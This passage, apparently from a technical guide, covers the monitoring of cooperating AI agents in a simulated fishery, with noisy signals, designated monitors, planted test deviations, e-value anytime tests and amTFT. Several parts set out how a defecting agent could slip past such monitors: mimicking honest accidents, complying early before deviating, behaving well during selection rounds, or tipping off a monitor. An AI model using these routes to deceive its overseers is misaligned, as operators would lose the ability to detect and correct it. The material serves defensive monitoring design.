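A better signal reduces this cost. If the signal were bad in 5% of honest rounds and 50% of rounds with a defection, the cost would fall to about 0.2 points. Greater patience doesn't reduce the cost, and only lets a shorter punishment produce a loss of 5.

For agents with δ = 0.95, a loss of 5 points takes six rounds of mutual defection to impose. Honest cooperation lasts five rounds on average before a bad signal arrives. Both agents would therefore defect in about six of every eleven logged rounds, although neither has departed from the agreed policy. A monitor that counts defections would misjudge this pair unless it also records the public signal and is given the punishment rule.

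### Reviewing evidence in batches

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that agents can sometimes cooperate more if they learn about the signals less often.

Suppose a monitor collects the signals for two rounds, tells the agents nothing in between, and triggers punishment only if both signals were bad. If both agents cooperate in both rounds, the chance of punishment is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If one agent defects in one round, the chance is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Deterring a single defection now takes a loss of 2/(0.12 − 0.04) = 25 points, five times as much as before. But agents that cooperate face only a 4% chance of punishment, so they lose on average 0.04 × 25 = 1 point per batch, or half a point per round. Their average rises from about 2 points per round to about 2.5. An agent that defects in both rounds faces a 36% chance of punishment,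 so it has even less reason to defect twice than once.

The agents must not see the first signal before they choose their second move. If they saw that it was good, they would know that punishment could no longer follow in this batch, and both would defect.

The size of the possible punishment limits how far this can be extended. With δ = 0.95, imposing a loss of 25 points already requires more than 50 rounds of mutual defection. The same rule over three rounds would require a loss of 125 points, but permanent defection leaves these agents only 40 points worse off than permanent cooperation.

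When signals are noisy, waiting longer between reviews reduces the number of innocent agents that a monitor punishes but gives real defectors more time. Waiting had no benefit in the earlier result, where a review every 20 rounds destroyed cooperation that a review every round would sustain, because those signals contained no errors. Even with noisy signals, the review has to come before the resource can collapse. If a lake can fail in the third round, there is hardly room for even a two-round batch.

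Some signals are too weak for any arrangement to rescue. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that an agent can be kept from a deviation only if

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability is the average squared relative change that the deviation causes in the signals' probabilities. Payoff variance matters because an agent whose payoff hardly ever varies has little to gain or lose. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, in which each agent's action produces its own signal. For δ = 0.95, their inequality implies that if the signals are right 60% of the time, both agents can cooperate in at most 89% of rounds, with later rounds given less weight. At 51% accuracy, the maximum is about 7%.

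The bound holds regardless of who sees the signals, even if a neutral mediator sees all of them and the agents see none. So an operator with poor sensors should improve the sensors before reorganising the monitors.

### Central, peer and designated monitors

A central monitor collects all the evidence in one place. Alternatively, the agents can watch each other as peers. An operator can also designate a separate program that only monitors. The hospital system uses a designated monitor that is also central.

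In *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone point out that collecting everything centrally adds delay and network traffic, and breaks the isolation that engineers deliberately build between components. But monitors that see only part of a system make mistakes too. In one of their examples, a smart-home monitor has to check that coffee starts brewing when the tenants get up and go to the bathroom, but it can access only the motion sensors, not the coffee machine. A simple monitor would assume that no coffee was being made and report a violation. The monitors that Catta and colleagues designed can instead return an undecided verdict, and exchange information with other monitors when the answer justifies the extra messages. In their smart-home tests, this produced more conclusive verdicts than existing methods.

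Kaminka and Tambe compared central and distributed monitoring in a team of two attack helicopters and a scout. The attackers were supposed to land at a landmark while the scout flew on, but in one run a sensor failed and an attacker flew on with the scout. The pilots in such incidents noticed nothing, though human observers usually saw quickly that something had gone wrong.

Kaminka and Tambe define a teamwork failure as team members following different team plans. They went through all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the landmark, six of which are failures. One attacker watched the whole team and, whenever another pilot's behaviour was ambiguous, assumed that the team agreed. It raised no false alarms but missed two of the six failures. When it assumed disagreement instead, it caught all six but raised false alarms in both healthy cases. Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed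 rule based only on the level of agreement can avoid both kinds of error. A more complex central scheme kept both interpretations and triggered verification when they conflicted, which happened in four of the eight cases.

Then they had every pilot watch the others, using the simple rule that assumes agreement. For each of the six failures, at least one pilot noticed the problem, and nobody raised a false alarm. Teams can get the same result in general if, for any two team plans, at least one member behaves visibly differently under each, and everyone watches these key members.

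The result depends on the pilots sharing a goal. Agreement is a reasonable assumption when team members are trying to agree, because their disagreements are rare accidents. But a defector can choose behaviour that looks like the agreed plan from outside, removing the visible difference that the theorem requires.

Which pilot notices the problem also matters. When only the scout missed the landmark, the attackers landed and saw the scout flying ahead, as the plan required. Only the scout could tell that something was wrong, so detection relied on the agent at fault. A scout has good reason to report the mismatch if its sensor is broken, but would keep quiet if it had defected.

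The method also looks for disagreement rather than harm, and five fishing agents that all decide to overfish agree perfectly. A designer can avoid this problem by listing the acceptable combinations of states, as Browning, Kaminka and Veloso do in *Principled Monitoring of Distributed Agents for Detection of Coordination Failure*. Their optimistic policy raises an alarm only if no acceptable combination fits the observations, so it never gives a false alarm. Their pessimistic policy raises an alarm if any unacceptable combination fits, so it never misses a failure. Both are of little use if the monitor measures only the fish left in the lake. With 50 tons left, the optimistic policy raises no alarm because each agent could have caught 10 tons. The pessimistic policy raises one because one agent could have caught 14 tons and another 6, and it would do the same after every round in which the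 agents kept the agreement.

### Giving the monitor a reason to look

Monitoring takes effort, and in a fishery the benefit of catching an overfisher goes to everyone. Peers can therefore free-ride on each other's monitoring, just as they can on each other's restraint. A designated monitor can shirk too, because when all the agents behave, its reports are the same whether or not it looks. Rewarding it for each alarm encourages false accusations, and rewarding it for rounds without alarms encourages it to ignore violations.

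Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed that the operator occasionally and secretly tell an agent to deviate, and pay the monitor for catching it. The monitor doesn't know which rounds contain a planted deviation, so it has to look at all of them.

In an invented example, a monitor loses 1 point for each round it checks, and the operator plants a deviation in 5% of rounds. With a reward of 30 points per catch, a monitor that checks every round earns an average of 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.5 points a round, while one that never checks or raises an alarm earns nothing. A monitor that raises an alarm every round without checking would earn an average of 1.5 points, but a fine of 2 points for each false alarm turns that into a loss of 0.4. The reward needed to make checking worthwhile rises as planted deviations become rarer.

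The operator can't penalise the monitor for every alarm it raises in a round without a planted deviation, because it may have caught a real defector, so someone has to check those alarms. The scheme also fails if the agent tells the monitor about the planted deviation, because the monitor can then collect the reward without looking. Hammond and colleagues' warning about overseers that cooperate with the agents they check applies here too.

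A planted deviation can also do damage. In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, and an agent in the fishery that sees a planted overcatch could react the same way. Planting the deviation only in the records the monitor reads would protect the lake, but a monitor that can spot doctored records could pass the test and still ignore real deviations.

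### Field trials with human monitors

Villages and neighbourhoods that share a forest or a water supply face the same problem, and researchers have tested monitoring there with random assignment. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, coordinated trials in six countries. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Purohit's policy brief of the same title gives the design:

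| Country | Resource | Monitored communities | Control communities | Main measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 | Deforestation |
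| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

The organisers trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource for at least a year, and residents received the results through meetings, leaflets or posters. Pooling the six trials, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, all by "modest amounts". Purohit reports that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Neighbours in these communities already knew each other, and many of the communities had local rules, so the size of the effect does not predict how well monitoring would work on software agents.

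Paying the monitors did not guarantee that they would monitor. In five countries, at least 80% of the communities monitored in every quarter, but far fewer did in Brazil. Purohit suggests that local partners had a weaker presence there and that the measuring equipment did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes the implementation as careful and notes that groundwater is hard to measure.

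The Ugandan trial is the most useful of the six for deciding what to observe, because it also measured forest that nobody had been asked to watch. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports that six paid monitors per village walked set paths into the forest every month and presented their findings at village meetings. The effect on the overall index of forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

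That average combined two opposite changes. In the monitored areas, satellite images showed forest loss in 0.2% of the pixels, compared with 0.4% in control villages, which amounts to about 450 square metres less forest lost per village. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how the analysis treats neighbouring pixels. In less closely watched forest nearby and in the forest of neighbouring villages, losses were about 12,600 square metres per village higher than in the control group. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute at least part of this extra loss to villagers who moved their cutting elsewhere for fear of punishment.

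Their comparison was possible only because satellites covered the whole forest, including the parts the village monitors never visited. An operator who records catches from one lake needs at least a rough measure of fishing in the other lakes the same agents can reach. Otherwise, a fall in recorded catches may only mean that the agents have started fishing elsewhere.

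## Testing agents' actions against the agreed policy

Even with a reliable record of each agent's catches, a monitor has to decide when the record shows a deviation. Agents that try to keep the agreement sometimes overfish by accident, for instance because they misjudge the fish stock. The monitor needs a rule that tolerates occasional overfishing but responds to a pattern of it.

One simple rule is to test every agent after every round and raise an alarm whenever a result is so unusual that a compliant agent would produce it only 1% of the time. Five agents over 100 rounds require 500 tests. If every agent complies and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The chance reaches 50% within the first 14 rounds.

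Making each test stricter doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% over 100 rounds would require a rate of about 0.05% per test, and a single overcatch can't meet that threshold if accidental ones happen in one round out of twenty. The monitor could instead rerun an ordinary test on all the rounds so far, but each rerun adds another chance of a false alarm. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps re-analysing data until something looks significant. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance, but a monitor can't, because it has no planned end and should raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

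### Betting against compliance

Gauthier and colleagues treat monitoring as a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets in every round that the agent is not complying with the agreed policy. If the agent complies, the monitor can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the agent has deviated.

Suppose a compliant agent exceeds its quota by accident in 5% of rounds, and the monitor suspects that this agent does so in 20%. A suitable bet multiplies the monitor's money by the ratio of the two probabilities:

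| What the agent does | Probability if it complies | Probability if it deviates as suspected | Money multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the quota | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Keeps to the quota | 95% | 80% | 0.84 |

If the agent complies, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value, which is any quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent complies.

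The monitor reinvests everything in each round, so its money is the running product of the e-values. One overcatch brings it to 4, and each round of restraint then reduces it by 16%. Four overcatches in the first nine rounds would bring it to 108.

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives a threshold for raising an alarm. If the agent complies, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with one unit and stopped on reaching 100 would end up with more than one unit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. Because the bound covers all rounds together, the monitor can check the product after every round, indefinitely, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 1%. It can also change its bets in light of earlier rounds, provided that each new bet is fair when the monitor places it.

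With several agents, the monitor keeps a separate product for each and raises an alarm when any product reaches n/α, where n is the number of agents. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across all agents, at or below α. For five agents and α = 0.05, the threshold is 100. Each compliant agent then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it, so the chance of any false alarm in the group is at most 5%.

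### Testing for a gain in a single round

Gauthier and colleagues apply this method in two tests. One, the payoff test, requires no knowledge of the agreed policy. It checks whether any agent would have earned more on average by always choosing some other action while the others made the same moves. If no agent would have, the group is in a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

For each agent and each alternative action, the monitor calculates X, the agent's actual payoff minus the payoff the alternative would have brought, with all payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1. The e-value is 1 − λX, where λ is the share of its money the monitor bets. The e-value exceeds 1 whenever the alternative would have brought a higher payoff. The threshold is the number of available actions, summed over all agents, divided by α.

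This test raises an alarm about the cooperation that the earlier sections set out to protect. If two agents always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 points but would have got 5 by defecting. After rescaling, these payoffs are 0.6 and 1, so X is −0.4, and with a stake of 0.4 the product grows by 16% a round. With two agents, two actions each and α = 0.05, the threshold is 80, which the product passes in round 30. If cooperation has collapsed and both agents always defect, each gets 1 point but would have got 0 by cooperating alone, so the product shrinks and the test raises no alarm.

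The test's statistics are sound, but its hypothesis is wrong. It detects agents giving up a gain in the current round, which is what agents do when they cooperate because they expect to meet again. The test also assumes that agents choose each action with the same probability in every round, regardless of what happened before, which rules out tit-for-tat and every other strategy that responds to the past.

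The payoff test could still be useful to people who want cooperation to fail, such as drivers facing two petrol stations that both keep their prices high. Gauthier and colleagues list detecting collusion as one possible use. The monitor would need a model of demand to work out how much each station would have earned at another price.

A correct alarm may still flag the wrong agents. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, each scored on its average result against the other 19. Fifteen players chose at random with equal probabilities, as the equilibrium requires, and five chose rock 60% of the time. Most alarms flagged the fifteen compliant players. Because rock was so common, each of them would have gained by switching to paper. The other five would have gained less, because a player does not play against itself, so each faced one fewer rock-heavy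 opponent. The gain works out at about 0.053 for each compliant player and 0.042 for each of the other five.

### Testing against a written policy

The compliance test is the better choice when cooperation is sustained by repeated interaction. It compares each action's probability under a suspected deviation with its probability under the agreed policy, as in the quota example. Gauthier and colleagues developed it for games in which the situation changes from round to round. In such games, checking directly for an equilibrium would require working out how every alternative course of play would have gone.

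The probabilities in this test can depend on the state of the environment. In the fishery, the agreed policy could be to take a tenth of the current stock, so a catch of 9 tons would follow the policy at a stock of 90 tons but exceed it at a stock of 60. The state can also include whether a punishment is under way. If the written policy included the rule of suspending cooperation after every bad signal, the two agents that followed this rule would pass the test, even though they defected in about six rounds of every eleven.

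If the agreed policy never allows an action, a single occurrence multiplies the product by infinity and triggers an alarm. A monitor with accurate records can therefore enforce absolute limits immediately. It has to wait only when compliant agents sometimes take the same actions as defectors.

For deviations of that kind, Gauthier and colleagues prove that

expected detection time ≤ (log b + C) / KL,

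where b is the threshold and log is the natural logarithm. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the multiplier when the agent really follows the suspected deviation, and measures how much evidence one round provides. For the agent that exceeds its quota 20% of the time, it is 0.2 × log 4 + 0.8 × log 0.84, or about 0.14. C is the largest change, up or down, that one round can make to the logarithm of the product. The bound needs it because the product can overshoot the threshold.

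In the next table, a compliant agent exceeds the quota 5% of the time, there are five agents, and α is 0.05. The formula gives a lower limit on the average without C, because the product has to reach at least 100, and an upper limit with C. The last two columns use the earlier formula for a steady extra catch, with an agent that exceeds the quota taking 20 tons from the lake instead of 10.

| Defector exceeds the quota in | Average detection time, without C | Average detection time, with C | Average extra catch per round | Round in which the lake fails |
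|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of rounds | 2.4 rounds | 3.9 rounds | 8 tons | 3 |
| 20% of rounds | 33 rounds | 43 rounds | 2 tons | 5 |
| 10% of rounds | 223 rounds | 257 rounds | 1 ton | 6 |

The test detects only the most blatant defector about fast enough to keep the lake from failing. This agent overcatches in both of the first two rounds 64% of the time, which multiplies the product by 256 and triggers the alarm at the end of round two. Averaged over all possible sequences, the alarm takes 3.0 rounds. With the other two defectors, the lake fails long before the average time to an alarm. Even over the 12 rounds of a full GovSim run, an agent that exceeds the quota 20% of the time has only an 11% chance of triggering the alarm.

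The comparison makes the lake look more resilient than it is, because it spreads the extra catch evenly over the rounds and ignores accidents by the other four agents. With fixed quotas and no margin, a single accidental overcatch of 10 tons in the first round would make the lake fail in the fourth. An agreed policy that allows for accidents has to leave some spare fish, which also gives the monitor more time.

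Accepting more false alarms does little to speed up detection, because detection time depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Raising α to 50% would cut the average for the agent in the middle row only from 33 rounds to 16. For the same reason, doubling the number of agents would add only five rounds. Reducing accidents helps far more. If compliant agents exceeded the quota in 1% of rounds instead of 5%, the average would be 11 rounds at the original α. An operator who wants faster alarms should therefore first try to reduce accidental overcatches, for instance with clearer instructions or a calculator for the quota. Recording the size of each catch would also help if deliberate overcatches tend to be larger than accidental ones.

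### Small deviations

For small deviations, detection time grows as one over the square of the deviation's size, so a deviation half as large takes about four times as long to detect. This is because a typical bet makes less profit, and fewer rounds are profitable, as the agent's behaviour approaches the agreed policy. In the quota example, an agent that exceeds the quota 10% of the time is 5 percentage points above the accident rate, and detection takes 223 rounds. At 7.5%, or 2.5 points above the accident rate, detection takes about 800 rounds.

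Gauthier and colleagues checked this relationship in two simulated games. In the first, a simplified football match on a grid of 20 squares, an attacker tries to carry a ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. They calculated an equilibrium policy for the attacker and adjusted it so that every move had at least a 1% probability, because a single move with zero probability would have revealed the deviation immediately. They then mixed in between 5% and 50% timid play, with 150 trials at each level. Timid play cuts the probability of moving towards the goal by 90% and has the attacker retreat or wait instead. Average detection times followed the predicted curve. Gauthier and colleagues had fitted the curve to the result at 50%, so the experiment supports its shape but does not test the predicted number of rounds.

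In the football game, the monitor knew exactly which deviation to look for. A real monitor seldom does, and a wrong guess can make it miss a defection. Suppose it bets that an agent exceeds the quota 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. In a typical five rounds, the agent exceeds the quota once, which multiplies the monitor's money by 16, and stays within it four times, each of which multiplies the money by 0.21. The monitor is left with about 3% of its money, even though the agent is defecting. Betting on 20% when the truth is 80% is much safer, since detection still takes only about 4.3 rounds, ignoring overshoot. A monitor that has to choose one bet should therefore bet on a modest deviation.

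It can also divide its money among several bets, so that it doesn't have to guess which one is correct. With a third each on 80%, 20% and 10%, the correct bet starts with a third of a unit and has to grow to 300 times that amount. This raises the limits without C only slightly, from 2.4, 33 and 223 rounds to at most 3.0, 41 and 276.

The other game tested this approach. Three predators hunt one prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and the agreed policy is to move at random. One predator secretly chases the prey some of the time. The monitor was not given this frequency and spread its money over five possibilities. Detection times again followed the inverse-square curve. In a sample run where the chasing strategy had a weight of 60%, the product rose to 9.5 after four moves, fell to 4.3 when the predator stood still, and reached 30 after eight moves, above the threshold of 20. The product dropped to 8.4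 on the next move, but the alarm remained valid because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the threshold. A monitor that checked the product only every 12 moves would have missed the crossing.

Under the inverse-square rule, smaller deviations are harder for a monitor of the fishery to detect before the lake collapses. Halving a steady overcatch postpones the collapse by about one round but makes detection take about four times as long. A patient defector whose overcatches resemble honest accidents can therefore cause a collapse before any test based on how often it exceeds its quota detects it. To protect the lake, the operator needs a margin in the quotas or a rule that lowers everyone's catch when the stock falls, neither of which requires knowing who is responsible.

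### Flagging several agents at once

In a large group, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% can make the monitor very slow. The monitor can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of innocent agents among those it flags, with the share counted as zero when it flags nobody. This lets it use a lower threshold when several agents look suspicious at once. For five agents and α = 0.05, it raises an alarm if one product reaches 100, two reach 50, three reach 33, four reach 25 or all five reach 20.

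If nobody is deviating, every flagged agent is innocent, and the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false alarm. The two forms of control differ only when an agent is actually defecting. An innocent agent whose product has reached 50 through bad luck may then be flagged together with a defector whose product is also at 50. This may be acceptable if the alarm leads to a closer look, but less so if it leads directly to a penalty.

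Gauthier and colleagues prove that the lower thresholds never delay the first alarm. The benefit depends on how many agents are deviating, so the lower thresholds would rarely matter with a single defector among five agents, as in the fishery experiments. In a two-player game with two weak deviations, detection was 1.15 times faster. In the rock-paper-scissors game, where the monitor tracked 60 combinations of player and alternative action, the average detection time fell from 2,025 rounds to 1,248. It fell to 802 when the monitor used the first 50 rounds to choose the ten most suspicious combinations and tested only those in later rounds. The guarantee still holds because no round is used for both choosing and testing, but a defector that behaves well during the first 50 rounds may escape testing.

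The guarantees held in simulation. When both players in the two-player game followed the equilibrium and the limit on false alarms, α, was set at 20%, the monitor raised false alarms in 1% of 300 runs if it staked 5% of its money per round, and in 15% if it staked 40%.

### Deviations that change over time

All these detection times assume that the deviation is already under way when monitoring begins and stays the same. An agent can delay detection by complying at first. Suppose the monitor bets on a 20% rate and the agent complies for 100 rounds. The product typically falls to about 0.0001. If the agent then starts to exceed its quota 20% of the time, detection takes about 100 rounds instead of 33, because the product has to recover from that low value.

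The monitor could reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as in CUSUM, a classical method for detecting a change at an unknown time. But each reset creates another chance of a false alarm, so Ville's limit no longer applies over an unlimited period.

Capitaine and colleagues face the same choice in their two versions of test-then-punish, a strategy in which players cooperate until a test detects a deviation. The players have agreed on a probability for each action but can observe only the actions taken.

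The anytime version keeps a running product and estimates the agent's behaviour from its own record instead of assuming a particular deviation. If an agent has exceeded the quota in three of its first ten rounds, the test estimates its probability of doing so in the next round as (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one third. The added numbers prevent estimates of zero. If the agent then exceeds the quota again, the test divides this estimate by 0.05, the probability under the agreed policy, and multiplies the product by the result, about 6.7. Because each estimate uses only earlier rounds, the expected multiplier is 1 for an agent that follows the policy, so the threshold of n/α still limits false alarms over any number of rounds.

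Capitaine and colleagues prove that this test detects an agent in finite time if the agent's probabilities differ enough from the agreed ones and never change. Their bound on the detection time has two parts, the second of which contains an unspecified constant. The first part alone comes to 1,331 rounds for an agent that exceeds the quota 20% of the time, compared with 33 for a monitor designed to detect that specific violation. The bound therefore establishes that detection will happen but gives little indication of when. The proof does not cover an agent that changes its behaviour after a long record of compliance. Such an agent could remain undetected for some time, because the estimate still includes all its earlier rounds.

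As before, agents must be more patient for cooperation to hold when detection is slow. Capitaine and colleagues derive a condition like the earlier δᵏ ≥ 0.5, with the longest expected detection time in place of k. False alarms raise the threshold above 0.5, because compliant agents risk punishment too. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is about 0.54, so a test that takes 33 rounds requires a discount factor of at least 0.98.

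The batch version covers every deviation, including those that change over time. It divides the game into blocks of equal length and compares how often each agent chose each action in a block with the agreed probabilities. Each block is tested separately, so good behaviour in one cannot make up for deviations in the next. An agent can arrange its actions within a block however it likes, but it passes only if their proportions are close to the agreed ones. Capitaine and colleagues show that this limits how much the agent can gain by deviating.

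The drawback of testing in repeated blocks is that a false alarm eventually becomes certain if the agreed policy involves chance. Suppose that each block lasts 50 rounds and the monitor flags any agent that exceeds the quota in eight or more of them. A compliant agent that accidentally exceeds the quota in 5% of rounds will be flagged in 0.3% of blocks, so a group of five such agents has a 1.6% chance of a false alarm per block. Over 100 blocks, that chance rises to 80%. An agent that exceeds the quota in 20% of rounds has an 81% chance of being flagged in each block, so detecting it takes about 62 rounds on average. Because the monitor waits until the end of each block, even an agent that overfishes in every round isn't flagged until round 50.

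Longer blocks make false alarms rarer, but the formal result uses very long ones. For five agents with two actions each, the formula gives about 1.2 million rounds per block to guarantee that no agent can gain more than a tenth of the payoff range by deviating. A block of 50 rounds may work well in practice, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

The theorem also applies only to games in which a round's payoffs do not depend on earlier rounds, and in the fishery they do. Under a rule that allows seven overcatches per block, an agent could catch 20 tons instead of 10 in each of the first three rounds, and the fish stock would collapse in the third. The batch test therefore covers any deviation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not protect a resource that can collapse before the end of a block.

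### What the monitor must know in advance

Every test in this section needs some information before the first round:

| Test | Required information | Deviations with a detection guarantee | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff test | Each agent's payoff from its action and from every alternative | Steady behaviour that leaves some agent a single-round gain | α in total |
| Compliance test | The probability of each action in each state under the agreed policy, and one or more suspected deviations | Steady deviations among those suspected | α in total |
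| Anytime test-then-punish | The probability of each action under the agreed policy | Steady deviations above a minimum size | α in total |
| Batch test-then-punish | The probability of each action under the agreed policy, and a block length | Any, if payoffs do not depend on earlier rounds | Per block only |

All four tests also need a record of each agent's actions, so a monitor that sees only the remaining stock cannot use them. The operator has to choose how many false alarms to accept and the smallest deviation worth detecting. No test can guarantee detecting arbitrarily small deviations in a fixed time.

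The agreed policy, expressed as probabilities, is usually the hardest input to supply. An agreement may limit each agent to a tenth of the stock, but it will not specify how often an honest agent exceeds that limit by mistake. The operator has to estimate this rate from trial runs, and short trials are not enough. If an agent exceeds the quota five times in 100 rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 11%. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem because they had scripted the players in their games and knew the exact probabilities.

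A wrong estimate of the accident rate invalidates the limit on false alarms. If compliant agents exceed the quota 8% of the time instead of 5%, the bet in the first table multiplies the monitor's money by 1.09 on average, even when the agents are honest. If the true accident rate is 10%, an honest agent exceeds the quota as often as the defector in the bottom row of the detection table, and a monitor looking for that defector would flag the honest agent after about 223 rounds. The same would happen if the estimate was right at first but fishing later became harder to control, because these tests detect any departure from the written probabilities, whatever its cause.

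## Telling a defecting agent from a changed environment

Suppose the fishery's lake starts a round with 90 tons of fish instead of 100. One of the five agents may have taken 15 tons instead of 10 in the previous round, leaving 45 tons that then doubled. Or all five may have kept to 10 tons each, and the remaining 50 tons grew by a factor of only 1.8. If catches and growth continue at the same rates, the stock falls to 70 and then 30 tons in the first case, and to 72 and then 40 tons in the second. Either way, the lake cannot meet demand two rounds later.

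A test against a fixed quota of 10 tons would again miss the decline in the second case. It can also raise false alarms. If regrowth rose to a factor of 2.5, the group could safely take 60 tons a round, but the test would flag any agent that took 12.

### Checking the environment before blaming an agent

An operator can tell a defecting agent from a changed environment by writing the agreed policy as a function of the state, comparing agents that faced the same state, and testing the environment separately. There is a case against an agent only if it still stands out after these checks.

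The state has to include the regrowth factor as well as the stock. If the fish that remain multiply by g each round, the group can take a share of 1 − 1/g without shrinking the stock, which is half when g is 2 and 44% when g is 1.8. With a stock of 90 tons and g at 1.8, the agents can take 8 tons each, which leaves 50 tons to grow back to 90. Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, similarly concluded from a model of a renewable resource that carefully adjusted punishment was not enough to protect it, and that cooperators also had to pay attention to how much the resource could regrow.

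A monitor that compares agents with each other doesn't need to know the accident rate in advance. Suppose that murky water makes every agent misjudge its catch more often, and that ten rounds have exactly one overcatch each. If all five agents are equally prone to accidents, each overcatch has a one in five chance of being agent A's, however murky the water was in that round. A would have two of the ten on average. The chance that A has six or more is 0.6%, and the chance that any one of the five does is about 3%. Six or more overcatches by one agent are therefore evidence against it, while an even spread suggests a shared cause.

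The comparison is fair only if the agents face the same conditions. An agent at the shallow end of the lake may have more accidents than the rest without defecting. The comparison also won't reveal overfishing if all five agents start at the same time.

To check whether the environment has changed, the monitor subtracts the published catches from the opening stock and divides the next opening stock by what was left. In the first case above, this gives 90/45 = 2, so regrowth is normal and the high catch explains the decline. In the second, it gives 90/50 = 1.8, so regrowth is below normal.

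The calculation is only reliable if agents report their catches accurately. If an agent takes 15 tons and reports 10, the monitor will calculate a factor of 1.8 and wrongly conclude that regrowth has slowed. Measuring the stock again just after fishing distinguishes the two cases, because an unreported catch lowers that reading and slow regrowth doesn't. The monitor can also miss slower regrowth if the lake still refills completely. If the agents leave 60 tons, the stock returns to its limit of 100 as long as the factor is at least 1.67, so the monitor won't notice a drop from 2 to 1.7.

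| Catches, given the stock | Regrowth | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent high | Normal | That agent has changed | Examine its record and messages |
| All agents high | Normal | A shared cause, such as a model update, or joint defection | Check what changed for all of them |
| All normal | Slow | The environment has changed, or someone is hiding catches | Measure the stock after fishing, then lower the quotas |
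| One agent high | Slow | Both, or one agent has not adjusted to the slower regrowth | Give the agents the new regrowth figure and see whether it adjusts |

### Estimating what an action gained

A high catch does not always benefit the agent that takes it, and two agents can cooperate in slightly different ways. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) therefore judged actions by their estimated value to the agent that took them. Their algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes a sequence of moves.

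Before the game, the designer trains two policies by having copies of an agent play each other. Copies rewarded for the sum of both players' scores learn a cooperative policy, and copies rewarded only for their own score learn a selfish one. During the game, the amTFT agent follows these steps:

1. It compares the partner's action with what the cooperative policy would have done in the same state. If they match, the partner's debit for that turn is zero.
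2. If they differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average score is the debit.
3. It adds the debit to a running total and continues to cooperate while the total stays below a threshold.
4. When the total passes the threshold, it plays the selfish policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than the partner had gained. It then resets the total and cooperates again.

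In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each defection against a cooperator adds a debit of 5 − 3 = 2 points. With a threshold of 3, the agent ignores the first defection and responds to the second, when the total reaches 4. The partner loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection, so three rounds of punishment take away 6 points, more than the 4 it gained. A higher threshold tolerates more estimation errors but lets the partner gain more from defecting before the agent responds.

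Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins on a 5 × 5 grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. They compared amTFT with a grim trigger that defects permanently once the partner's action differs from the one its own cooperative policy prescribes.

| Strategy | Score when both players use it | Score against a defector, relative to mutual defection | What the partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
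|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because two agents trained to cooperate can take different routes to the same coin, and grim trigger treated every such difference as defection. A monitor that compares each agent's moves with those of one model cooperator would make the same mistake. In a further test in Coins, new agents trained against amTFT learned to cooperate, while those trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

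A monitor can calculate debits without carrying out the punishment, but it should not rely on them alone. Suppose an agent takes 15 tons from the full lake, and all five agents then take a tenth of the stock in each of the 11 remaining rounds. The stock settles at 90 tons, so everyone catches 9 tons a round instead of 10. The overfisher gains 5 tons at once and loses 11 later, which gives a debit of −6. The amTFT agent would not respond, although the other four lose 44 tons between them. Because agents may overfish without working out the consequences, the monitor should also calculate how much each action reduces the others' catch.

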